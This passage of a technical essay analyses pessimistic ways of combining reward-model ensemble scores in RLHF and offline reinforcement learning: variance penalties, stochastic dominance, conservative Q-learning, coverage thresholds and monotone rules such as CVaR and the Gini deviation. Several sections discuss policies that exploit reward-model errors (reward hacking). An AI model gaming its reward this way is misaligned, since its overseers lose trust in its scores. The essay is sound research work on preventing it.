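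Penalties of this kind were already in use when Jin and colleagues published their proof. They cite two methods from 2020 that learn a model of the environment and plan pessimistically with it, and a third, conservative Q-learning, that directly lowers the estimated values of actions. The penalty can also be based on disagreement across an ensemble of value estimates. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) keep several tables of estimated action values, update each on a random half of the experience, and penalize the variance across the tables. Their system learns while acting, so it isn't an offline method. They also use this variance to approximate how much the actual returns vary, which is different from uncertainty about the average return.

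### Whether pessimism is the best policy

The guarantee shows that pessimism is safe when the best action has plenty of data, but not that it beats the alternatives. Xiao and colleagues compared it with choosing the highest estimate and choosing the highest *upper* bound, and found that all three have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor. Any method that does as well as possible in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best method in some other environment.

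Whether pessimism or optimism does better depends on which actions have ample data. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has it. Optimism does well if every bad action has it, which is a harder condition to meet. If five of ten actions are chosen at random to have ample data, the upper bound on the loss is smaller for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 251/252. Preference data for language models probably favor pessimism too, because they usually contain many ordinary good responses and few of the strange ones that heavy optimization finds. Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that pessimism does satisfy, which judges the loss in each environment relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value there.

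A Bayesian would object to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, if the belief about rewards is right and the goal is a high average reward, choosing the action with the highest expected reward is at least as good as any other policy, including a pessimistic one. A penalty is therefore justified only if we distrust the belief or think bad outcomes matter more than their effect on the average.

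### Quantiles and the standard-deviation shortcut

A lower confidence bound can be defined as a quantile of the belief about a response's reward. The 5 percent quantile, for example, is the value that the reward has a 5 percent chance of falling below. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) use an equivalent definition of stochastic dominance, in which A dominates B if A's quantile is at least as high as B's at every level and higher at one or more. A rule that ranks responses by their quantile at one fixed level therefore never ranks a dominated response above one that dominates it.

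If we treat an ensemble's five scores as the only possible values, each equally likely, every quantile up to the 20 percent level is the lowest score, so ranking by the 5 percent quantile is the same as ranking by the minimum. The 40 percent quantile is the second-lowest score. It protects against one member that scores a response too low, but it does not reflect how low that score is, so (−10, 0, 0, 0, 0) gets the same value as five zeros.

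Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is a shortcut to a quantile. For a normal (Gaussian) belief, the mean minus one standard deviation is the 16 percent quantile, and the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations is the 5 percent quantile. The shortcut also works for other distributions if all the beliefs being compared have the same shape and differ only in centre and spread. The point λ standard deviations below the mean must also lie within the distribution's range.

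A lower confidence bound can prefer a dominated option when the beliefs are exponential. An exponential distribution has a long upper tail, and its lowest possible value is exactly one standard deviation below its mean. Suppose two exponential beliefs start at 0 and have means of 1 and 2, so their standard deviations are also 1 and 2. The second stochastically dominates the first, but at λ = 1.5 their penalized scores are −1 and −0.5 respectively, so the dominated option scores higher. The lists (0, 0, 0, 0, x) also share a shape, and their lowest score is half a standard deviation below the mean, which matches the limit of λ = 0.5 for five members.

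A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a task with two equally likely states. The best policy earns 4 in one state and 10 in the other, and a worse policy earns 4 and 8. Their means per step are 7 and 6, and their variances are 9 and 4, so subtracting λ times the variance favors the worse policy whenever λ is above 0.2. Vadori and colleagues instead penalize only the variation that remains once the state and action are known. This task has no such variation, so the best policy scores higher at any λ.

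### The Gaussian defence

If beliefs are Gaussian, none of these violations can happen. A Gaussian belief with mean m and standard deviation s has quantiles m + zs, where z ranges over the real numbers. Plotted against z, these quantiles form a straight line with slope s. Two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so neither belief can have the higher quantile at every level. One normal distribution therefore dominates another only if their variances are equal and its mean is higher, as Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) note in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*. With equal variances, both responses receive the same penalty, whether it is based on the variance or the standard deviation, so the dominating response wins.

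The same holds when A's reward is at least as high as B's in every possible case, which is the counterpart of memberwise dominance. If the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, their difference is also Gaussian, and a Gaussian quantity that is never negative must be constant. The belief about A's reward is then the belief about B's reward shifted up by that constant, with the same spread.

The variance penalty has a further justification under this assumption, because a consistent person who always prefers a higher reward could use it. Johnstone and Lindley consider the utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−κx), where κ is positive and measures aversion to risk. This utility always rises with x, unlike the quadratic utility in Baron's reply to Borch. If all the options are Gaussian, maximizing its expected value means maximizing m − κs²/2, which is the variance penalty with λ = κ/2.

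This gives defenders of the penalties their best reply to the opening example. They can argue that the five scores are only a sample from a wider distribution of belief, and that the fifth member's score of 4 suggests this distribution is wide in both directions. A Gaussian with A's mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 1.6 puts a 25 percent chance on a reward below B's −0.3, although none of the five members scored A that low. On this view, A appears to dominate B only because the ensemble has just five members.

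The reply depends on assuming that the uncertainty is symmetric. Four identical scores and one far above them look nothing like a sample from a Gaussian, and they show no sign of a downward tail.

### Nearly dominated responses

Strict dominance between Gaussians is so rare that never violating it guarantees little. For example, it would be absurd to choose an option with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1.01, but this choice would not violate strict dominance, because the quantile lines cross 10,000 standard deviations below the means.

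Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues measure how close two distributions are to dominance by the share of quantile levels at which the order fails. In their example, athletes' results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under an old training program, and a mean of 0.337 and a standard deviation of 1.5 under a new one. If each athlete keeps the same rank under both programs, the new program is better for 75 percent of them and worse for the rest. A standard-deviation penalty with λ = 1 would choose the old program, because the old program scores −1 and the new one −1.163.

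For Gaussian beliefs, there is a limit to how far this penalty can go. Suppose it ranks B above A, so that

m_A − m_B < λ(s_A − s_B)

The probability that A, the rejected response, is better than B is Φ((m_A − m_B)/d), where d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. However the rewards are correlated, d is at least as large as the gap between s_A and s_B. If A has the larger spread, (m_A − m_B)/d is therefore below λ. If it doesn't, A has the lower mean and less than a 50 percent chance of being better. Either way, the probability that A is better is below Φ(λ), which is 69 percent at λ = 0.5 and 84 percent at λ = 1. Rejecting a response that is 80 percent likely to be better can be reasonable if it might also be very bad.

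For the variance penalty, the same argument gives a ceiling of Φ(λ(s_A + s_B)), which approaches 1 as the spreads grow. The table shows this ceiling at λ = 0.5 when the chosen response has a known reward (s_B = 0).

| Standard deviation of rejected response | Variance penalty | Penalty in standard deviations | Ceiling on the chance that the rejected response is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 60% |
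| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 99.99997% |

The third column also shows that the variance penalty subtracts a small fraction of a standard deviation when the spread is small and many standard deviations when the spread is large, so it does not correspond to any one level of confidence.

At λ = 0.5, a response whose reward has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10 gets a penalized score of 45 − 0.5 × 10² = −5. It therefore loses to a response with a certain reward of 0, even though its chance of a reward below 0 is about 3 in a million. The same happens with smaller rewards. Hahami and colleagues' recommended setting gives λ = 50 when the KL coefficient is 0.01, and a response with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.1 then loses to a certain 0, even though its chance of a reward below 0 is the same as in the first example.

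Exponential utility can justify even this choice, but only by giving enormous weight to very unlikely outcomes. With κ = 1 and a mean of 45, nearly all of the expected harm comes from rewards near −55, ten standard deviations below the mean. The decision depends entirely on the Gaussian formula being accurate that far from the mean, where no ensemble provides evidence. The soft minimum, which applies the same utility to the ensemble members' actual scores, never falls below the lowest score.

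### What five members can show

Five scores are too few to establish that a belief is Gaussian. Even if it is, Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of 71 percent. They still recommend the variance formula as a default because skewness and tail weight are even harder to estimate from so few scores. That difficulty is a practical reason to leave skewness and tail weight out of the formula, but it isn't evidence that the belief is Gaussian.

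They also suggest that the variance penalty's success in experiments means the scores in real ensembles are distributed fairly symmetrically, with a single peak. That success is weak evidence, because with a small λ the members' scores may rarely be far enough apart for the shape of the distribution to matter. The penalty would then work about as well with a skewed distribution.

A statistical test would not settle whether the scores are normally distributed. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues warn that failing to reject normality does not confirm it. With five scores, a test would also miss most departures from normality. No score in a list of five can be more than two standard deviations from the list's mean, so the tails can't be observed.

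There is also reason to expect that the uncertainty will not be normal in the cases that matter most, when a response may be exploiting the reward models. Johnstone and Lindley point out that a mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal. Beliefs about such a response should be a mixture of this kind, with one peak for the possibility that the response is as good as it looks and another at a lower value for the possibility that it isn't.

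If we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, five ensemble members support only a modest lower bound. Suppose the true reward is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members' scores. It then has a one-in-six chance of falling below all five scores, because it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require 19 members. Both figures are optimistic, because members that share an error can all score a response too high.

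A defender of the penalties can also fairly say that memberwise dominance in a small ensemble does not prove that one response is better, because the members can agree by chance. If each of five members chose between A and B by an independent coin flip, all five would prefer A with probability 1/32. Best-of-16 involves 120 pairs of responses, so on average 7.5 pairs would be unanimous in one direction or the other.

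Agreement among all five ensemble members that response A is better is evidence for A. If every rate of agreement was equally likely beforehand, there is a 6/7 chance, or about 86 percent, that a sixth member would also prefer A. That leaves room for doubt about A, but it doesn't explain why A's penalized score should fall when one member prefers A more strongly, unless a high score from one member is itself a sign that the response is bad.

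## Conservative Q-learning and penalties based on data coverage

Conservative Q-learning penalizes an action according to how rare it is in the data, regardless of how the reward models score it. It can reject a response that every ensemble member scores higher than the one it selects. But it never penalizes a response for a rise in that response's score, which the ensemble penalties can do.

### Why offline learning overrates missing actions

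A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward a system will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Q-learning fits these values to recorded steps. If taking a in s earned a reward r and led to situation s′, the target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next and γ discounts later rewards.

The policy favors actions with high Q-values, so it may choose an a′ that never appears in the data for s′. In that case no record corrects the Q-value of a′, and an offline system cannot try the action to find its real value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Q-value may be high only because of random initialization. The error then enters the target for the earlier step and spreads backwards.

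### The loss and its guarantee

To counter this, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual training loss:

α(average Q under μ − average Q under the data) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, which pulls the Q-value of each recorded action towards its target. The first term lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which usually favors actions the policy would choose. The second term raises the Q-values of recorded actions. The strength α scales both terms equally, so they cancel for an action equally common under μ and in the data.

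With only the first of these terms and a large enough α, every action's Q-value is, with high probability, at or below its true value. Adding the second term removes that guarantee. If μ is the policy itself, the policy's *average* Q-value is still at or below its true value, but the Q-values of individual actions can be too high. This weaker result is not enough for the regret guarantee in the previous section, which needed a valid error bound for each action.

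In return, the estimate is less pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual returns on a dataset from a simulated one-legged robot. The version with both terms underestimated the return by 43, compared with 151 for the version without the second term. They also tried the minimum rule on ensembles of Q-functions, which overestimated the return by 3.7 million with two members and by 24,000 with 20. Errors in Q-values compound because each estimate feeds into others. This doesn't happen with reward models, so the size of these errors won't carry over to them. The results still show that a monotone rule can give far too high a value when all the members are wrong in the same direction.

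### Two actions with known rewards

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, nothing follows it, and the target is just the reward r(a). Let b(a) be the action's share of the data. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(a) to zero gives α(μ(a) − b(a)) + b(a)(Q(a) − r(a)) = 0, and therefore

Q(a) = r(a) − α(μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

Suppose there are two actions, one making up 90 percent of the data and the other 10 percent, and μ gives them equal weight.

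| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share under μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| μ/b − 1 | −0.44 | 4 |
| Q-value | r + 0.44α | r − 4α |

The rare action has the higher Q-value only if its reward exceeds the common action's by more than 4.44α. This holds even if both rewards are known exactly, because the formula contains no measure of error. The table also illustrates the theorem, since the common action's Q-value is 0.44α too high but the average Q-value under μ is 1.78α too low.

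Equal weights give the right threshold for a version that Kumar and colleagues used in their experiments. In that version, μ(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), so it shifts as the Q-values change. When the two actions have the same Q-value, μ gives them equal weight, so the tie occurs at the same lead of 4.44α.

The required lead grows quickly as the action becomes rarer, from 49.5α for an action that makes up 1 percent of the data to about 500α for one that makes up 0.1 percent. For an action with no data, the squared term never applies and the loss keeps falling as Q(a) falls, so the penalty has no limit.

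*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that practitioners often set α between 1 and 10. At α = 1, the two actions tie when the rare one is 4.44 better. If that were a gap between Bradley–Terry reward model scores, annotators would be expected to prefer the rare action about 99 percent of the time. The range comes from Q-learning, though, and a suitable α depends on the units of the reward, so a developer working with reward model scores might choose a much smaller α.

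### A rare response and a rising score

Suppose response A from the opening example is the rare action, response B is the common one, and r is the mean of the members' scores. Then A's value is 0.8 − 4α and B's is −0.3 + 0.44α, so B has the higher value when α is above about 0.25. Like the variance penalty, conservative Q-learning can therefore rank a response above one that memberwise dominates it.

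If the fifth member's score for A rises from 4 to 9, A's mean rises to 1.8 and its penalty for rarity stays the same, so B now wins only if α is above 0.47. Under the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, however, the same change lowers A's score from −0.48 to −4.68.

If μ is fixed, raising a response's mean score raises its value by the same amount, as with the count-based penalties in the previous section. If μ adapts to the Q-values, the value still rises, but by less than the score.

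A coverage penalty cannot reverse the order of two responses that are equally common in the data and under μ, whereas the ensemble penalty can, however common they are. Collecting more examples of responses like A directly reduces the coverage penalty, but it helps with the ensemble penalty only if the members come to agree about A.

Some handicap for A is sensible while its score is uncertain, but not one of 4.44α once the score is known to be accurate.

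### Shrinking the penalty as data grow

The formula includes the action's share of the data but not the number of records, so at a fixed α the handicap is the same whether the rare action has ten records or 100,000. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their lower bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records for a situation. If the rewards are known exactly, α can be zero.

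In the two-action example, suppose sampling error inflates the estimated value of the equal-weight policy by at most ε. The penalty lowers that estimate by 1.78α, so α = ε/1.78 is enough to make it a lower bound on the policy's true value. The rare action then has to be better than the common one by 2.5ε.

The next table shows the lead the rare action needs as the number of records grows. In the third column, α starts at 1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. In the last column, the actions are ranked by their average reward minus two standard errors, assuming that individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

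| Records | Lead needed, α fixed at 1 | Lead needed, α shrinking | Lead needed, two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 4.44 | 0.44 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.44 | 0.044 | 0.0042 |

A developer who keeps α fixed while collecting more data will therefore keep rejecting better actions after the reason for rejecting them is gone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative: adjusting α during training according to the gap between Q-values for actions outside the data and actions inside it. This controls the size of the gap but does not tie α to the amount of evidence.

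Record counts are also hard to use with language models. A preference dataset may contain only two responses to each prompt, so almost every possible response has a count of zero. Coverage then has to be estimated with a model that generalizes across prompts and responses.

### Coverage penalties for language models

The KL penalty is already a coverage penalty of this sort, with the reference policy in place of the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that when μ is the policy π, conservative Q-learning amounts to maximizing estimated reward minus α times the average of π(a)/b(a) − 1 over the policy's actions. If a policy always takes an action with a 10 percent share, that penalty is 9α, while the KL penalty is β log 10, or 2.3β. If the share is 0.1 percent, the penalties are 999α and 6.9β.

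The KL penalty therefore penalizes rare actions much less. In the two-action example, where the reference policy chooses one action 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the trained policy makes the rare action more likely once its lead exceeds β log 9, or about 2.2β, which is about 0.022 at β = 0.01.

However, the reference policy may not resemble the data that the reward model learned from. A response can be common under the reference policy but unlike anything in the comparisons, or the reverse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), one earlier pessimistic version of DPO assumed that the reference policy had generated the data, and another needed access to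 a policy close to the one that had. The paper proposes a method that needs neither.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimate the reward model's data coverage directly. They treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action taken given the prompt and the text so far. Their reward model keeps the output layer that predicts the next token, and it learns from the preference data both to score responses and to predict their text. A token with a predicted probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported, and training sets its value to a floor below any value a response could otherwise earn. Other tokens keep their ordinary values, provided the policy avoids unsupported ones later in the response.

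Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores by comparing responses produced during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The learned reward model agreed with a gold reward model about which response was better in 75.9 percent of cases when the responses contained only supported tokens, but in only 58.1 percent when they contained unsupported ones. In two further runs, agreement fell from 71.6 to 62.3 percent and from 74.8 to 59.0 percent. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the drop may reflect later training in general.

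They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against learned reward models of three sizes. The gold score eventually fell without a penalty, and it fell under most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and four-member ensembles with the variance penalty or the minimum rule. It kept rising with the floor on unsupported tokens. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained with the floor beat the starting model in 61.5 percent of comparisons after 158 training steps. The figure was 51.8 percent with the minimum rule and 46.8 percent with no penalty.

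A threshold handles the two-action example better than conservative Q-learning does. A share of 10 percent is far above a threshold of 0.0001, so neither action is penalized and the better one is chosen. But a threshold is harsher on actions that fall below it, because no reward, however high or certain, can get them chosen. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well in the experiments, while training improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001.

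The test can also miss unusual responses, because it is applied to one token at a time. A response of 200 tokens that each had a probability of 0.001 would pass, even though the whole response is extraordinarily unlikely under the data. The reward model also disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, so a policy that stays within the data can still exploit many errors.

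### When conservatism goes too far

Recent work on robotics and other control tasks treats excessive pessimism as a practical problem. *RankQ* (2026) argues that conservative Q-learning sets no limit on how far it lowers the Q-values of unseen actions, so long training can make the values change too steeply from one action to the next for the policy to learn well. It also criticizes the method for preferring recorded actions over all others, even when many of the recordings show failed attempts. *RankQ* instead trains Q-values to rank successful actions above altered versions of them, such as the same action with noise added.

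The second complaint applies to preference data too, since annotators rejected half of the responses in a set of comparisons. A penalty based only on how common a response is penalizes rejected responses no more than preferred ones, so the reward term has to distinguish them.

Kim and Oh (2026) note in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that conservative Q-learning is very sensitive to α. They replace its one-step targets with targets that follow the recorded rewards over many steps. This keeps the Q-values closer to those of the policy that collected the data, so a mild penalty is enough to prevent overestimation. Their method did better than the one-step methods they compared it with on a standard set of control tasks, and it worked across a wide range of α. Multi-step targets can't be used when a whole response counts as a single action, because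 there are no later steps.

For language models, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that the KL penalty is too conservative towards some good policies. They retrain a reward model to give the responses that best-of-n selects with it low scores relative to a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the recorded preferences. On a summarization task, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Reinforcement learning with the retrained model and no KL penalty also produced a policy that performed well despite moving far from the data. Distance from the data is therefore an imperfect guide to quality, and a penalty on distance alone would have discouraged that policy.

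In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution in one stage of training makes reward hacking worse in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference policy. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models on GSM8K mathematics problems, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers. At each point they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values and took the difference. They measured damage as the area under this gap, counting only the periods when it was positive.

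| β in the first stage | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and the cumulative gap, with a p-value below 0.05. They tested only three values of β, and three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of falling in increasing order, so even the most favorable test cannot give a p-value below about 0.17. They acknowledge that three values are too few to establish the curve they fit, but they still present the increase as a finding.

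The measure is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. At the lowest β, the gap swung to about −3 million. Dividing by a starting value close to zero would produce a swing that large. If a run began with no correct answers, for example, every later correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the cumulative measure would count those periods as zero damage. The least conservative setting could then look safest because it got no answers right in its first batch of problems.

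Their explanation is also poorly supported. They propose that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve honestly. But entropy, which measures that variety, was almost identical across the three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative version's responses became slightly more varied in the second stage. Their proof is meant to show that entropy falls as β rises, but they derive the opposite. The second stage also used a stronger KL penalty at higher β, so the three runs differed in more than how conservative their first stage was.

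## Rules that never punish a higher score

A developer who combines an ensemble's scores with a monotone rule can use the ensemble's disagreement without ever counting a higher score against a response. Training needs a rule that gives every response a number, and checking for dominance is not enough because it leaves many pairs of responses unranked. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives these unranked pairs as one reason machine learning rarely uses stochastic dominance.

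Two lists of scores show how the rules differ. Response A, from the opening example, has scores of (0, 0, 0, 0, 4). Response E looks like a typical suspect response, in which four members score it 4 and the fifth scores it 0. It has the same proportion of high and low scores as the ten-member example of Hahami and colleagues. A and E have the same variance, so the two ensemble penalties subtract the same amount from both.

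If all five members give a response the same score, every rule below returns that score. So if a rule gives E a value of 2, E ties with a response that every member scores at 2.

### Averaging the lowest scores

The minimum rule is monotone because raising a member's score either raises the lowest score or leaves it unchanged. It gives both A and E a 0. It has no strength parameter to tune, but adding members to get better estimates also makes it more pessimistic. If the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 2.0 below.

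Using the second-lowest score prevents one member's unusually low score from deciding the result. A still gets 0, but E gets 4, the same as if no member had flagged it. E then beats an undisputed response at 3.9, although E's mean is only 3.2. The rule is monotone, but it doesn't reliably penalize disagreement.

A compromise is to average the lowest few scores, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. Averaging the lowest two gives A a 0 and E a 2. This uses both scores, so a harsher flag lowers the result. A developer can also choose a fraction that doesn't correspond to a whole number of members. The lowest 30 percent of a five-member ensemble is 1.5 members, so the lowest score gets a weight of two thirds and the second-lowest gets one third.

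These averages also provide a stricter test of a rule. A response *second-order* stochastically dominates another if the average of its lowest scores is at least as high at every cut-off, from the lowest score alone to the whole list, and higher at one or more. Cen and colleagues describe second-order dominance this way. First-order dominance implies it, so a rule that respects second-order dominance never ranks a first-order dominated response higher. Such a rule also never ranks a spread-out version of a list above the original when both have the same mean. Ranking by the second-lowest score fails this test because it places E above a response that every ensemble member scores at 3.2.

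A weighted average of the sorted scores is monotone if no weight is negative. It also respects second-order dominance if the weights never increase from the lowest score to the highest. The mean, the minimum and the average of the lowest scores meet both conditions.

### The lower of two draws

Another rule of this type picks two members at random, allowing the same one twice, and takes the lower of their two scores. A response's value is the average of that lower score over all possible picks. With five members, the scores sorted from lowest to highest get weights of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. A's value is 0.04 × 4 = 0.16, and E's is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56.

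Scoring a response by the average of the lower of two randomly picked scores also penalizes disagreement. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so the result is the mean score minus half the average gap between two random picks. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, call half the average gap the Gini deviation and propose it as a replacement for variance in reinforcement learning.

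With k members, the highest score's weight turns negative only if the coefficient on the Gini deviation exceeds k/(k − 1), which is 1.25 for five members. A coefficient of 1 is therefore safe for an ensemble of any size. The equivalent limit for the standard-deviation penalty falls as the ensemble grows.

At a coefficient of 1 the penalty is mild, because the Gini deviation is never more than 58 percent of the standard deviation. (Luo and colleagues state this bound with the variance instead, which can't be right because the Gini deviation and the variance have different units.) Taking the lowest of three draws is more cautious and gives A 0.03 and E 2.05. As the number of draws grows, the value approaches the minimum.

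Luo and colleagues studied returns that vary from one attempt to the next, but one of their examples shows how squaring can penalize success. In a maze with a reward of 20 at the goal, they examined a method that penalizes the variance of the reward at each step. The adjusted reward includes −λ times the squared reward, which at λ = 0.1 is −40 at the goal, twice the size of the reward itself. In their experiments, this adjustment kept the system from reaching the goal.

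### VAN-Flow's proof and its implementation

VAN-Flow, a method for learning robot control from recorded data, uses a version of the repeated-draws rule. Kang and Kwon (2026) present the method in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, and designed it for data in which the same action succeeds in some recordings and fails in others. VAN-Flow generates several candidate actions, predicts a probability distribution over 101 possible returns for each, and picks the action with the highest "variance-averse expectation". The spread in these distributions describes variation in outcomes, whereas an ensemble's spread describes doubt about a fixed reward.

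Kang and Kwon define two forms of this expectation. Their "spectral" form equals the expected lowest of δ + 1 draws, where δ sets the degree of caution, so δ = 1 gives the lower-of-two rule. They prove that this form respects first-order stochastic dominance, and the proof is straightforward because none of the weights is negative.

VAN-Flow uses the other form. It multiplies the probability of each possible return by the probability of doing strictly better, raised to the power δ, then rescales these weights to sum to 1. The highest return always gets zero weight, which can break monotonicity. At the default of δ = 2, the list (0, 0, 0, 3, 4) has a value of 0.23. Raising the 3 to a 4 ties the top two scores, so both get zero weight and the value drops to 0. Under the spectral form, the same change raises the value from 0.20 to 0.26.

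The implemented form therefore doesn't have the proven property. Kang and Kwon acknowledge that it has the property only up to an error, which shrinks as the probability spreads over more possible returns. They measured the error on one task, using 256 situations with 32 candidate actions each. The median difference between the two forms was 0.37 percent of the range of returns, and both led to the same action in 96.9 percent of situations. With 101 possible returns the guarantee nearly holds, but with five ensemble members it would not. The spectral form is the better choice for an ensemble, and it is no harder to compute.

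VAN-Flow had the highest average success rate, or tied for it, in eight of nine environments from the benchmark OGBench. On a noisy puzzle it reached 97 percent, while three other methods reached 100. Kang and Kwon also kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only how it reduced each distribution to a number. The success rates on one task from each of three mazes were:

| Maze | Mean | Average of lowest returns | Variance penalty | VAN-Flow's form |
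|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, humanoid robot | 77% | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| Maze with random teleporters, four-legged robot | 38% | 54% | 46% | 71% |
| Large maze, erratic data, four-legged robot | 84% | 2% | 85% | 93% |

The variance penalty beat the mean slightly on two of the mazes and clearly on the one with teleporters, and VAN-Flow's form beat both everywhere. The 2 percent result probably reflects a narrow choice of settings, because Kang and Kwon report the best setting they tried for each rival rule, and averaging over nearly all the returns would have scored close to the mean's 84 percent. They also tested "entropic risk", which is usually another name for the soft minimum, but they describe their version as a penalty on entropy, so it may be a different rule.

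Their results also depended heavily on the degree of caution, δ. On the maze with erratic data, the success rate was 94 percent at δ = 2, 65 percent at δ = 4 and zero at δ = 5. They didn't count how often the variance penalty led to a dominated action, so their results don't show that monotonicity explains the advantage of VAN-Flow's form.

### Penalizing only the shortfall

The variance and the standard deviation count deviations above the mean the same as deviations below it. A natural fix is to count only the shortfalls, the amounts by which scores fall below the mean. The downside absolute deviation is the average of max(0, m − R_i), where m is the mean score. The downside standard deviation is the square root of the average of the squares of these same terms.

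In *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (1999), Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that subtracting a multiple of either the average or the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean from the mean itself respects second-order dominance, provided the coefficient is at most 1. In *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (2001), they extend the result to cubes and every higher whole-number power of the shortfall. Higher powers give more weight to the largest shortfall, so at a coefficient of 1 the value moves towards the minimum as the power increases.

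The condition on the coefficient is needed because a high score still affects the penalty indirectly. Raising A's fifth score raises the mean, so the other four scores fall further short of it. Suppose a fraction q of the members score below the mean. With a coefficient of c on the downside absolute deviation, the weight of a member above the mean is

(1/k)(1 − cq)

A member's weight can't be negative when c is at most 1. For A, q is 0.8, so at c = 1 the fifth member's weight is 0.04 and A's value is 0.16. Using the downside standard deviation instead gives A a value of 0.08. E's value is 2.56 under the first version and 1.77 under the second.

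Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that the limit of 1 can't be raised if the rule has to work for every distribution. For an ensemble of k members, the absolute version stays monotone up to a coefficient of k/(k − 1), the same limit as the Gini deviation. They also show that the ordinary standard deviation is safe with a coefficient of up to 1 when both distributions are symmetric. This is consistent with the standard-deviation penalty failing earlier on (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), because raising the top score to 6 makes the list asymmetric.

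If a developer omits the square root and subtracts λ times the average *squared* shortfall, raising a score can again lower the value once the scores are far enough apart. At λ = 0.5, the value of (0, 0, 0, 0, x) rises until x = 6.25 and then falls.

Two gambles can have the same downside absolute deviation even when their shortfalls are distributed differently. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare an even chance of winning or losing 20 with a gamble that has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, a 1 percent chance of winning 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and a downside absolute deviation of 10. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński suggest breaking such ties in favour of the smaller standard deviation. The downside standard deviation needs no tie-breaker here, since it is 14 for the first gamble and 100 for the second.

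### Capping high scores before applying the variance penalty

A developer who has already tuned a variance penalty can keep λ and repair the rule. Maccheroni and colleagues lower any score above a cap to the cap and then apply the usual penalty. They set the cap so that it is exactly 1/(2λ) above the mean of the capped scores, the furthest a score can be before a further rise counts against the response. The cap κ solves

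average of max(0, κ − R_i) = 1/(2λ)

At λ = 0.5 the right side is 1. The cap for A is 1.25, because the four zeros each fall 1.25 short of it, which averages to 1 over the five members. The capped list (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.25) has a penalized score of 0.125, the highest that any list of the form (0, 0, 0, 0, x) gets under the ordinary variance penalty. E's high scores are 0.8 above its mean, which is less than 1, so they aren't capped and E's penalized score stays at 1.92.

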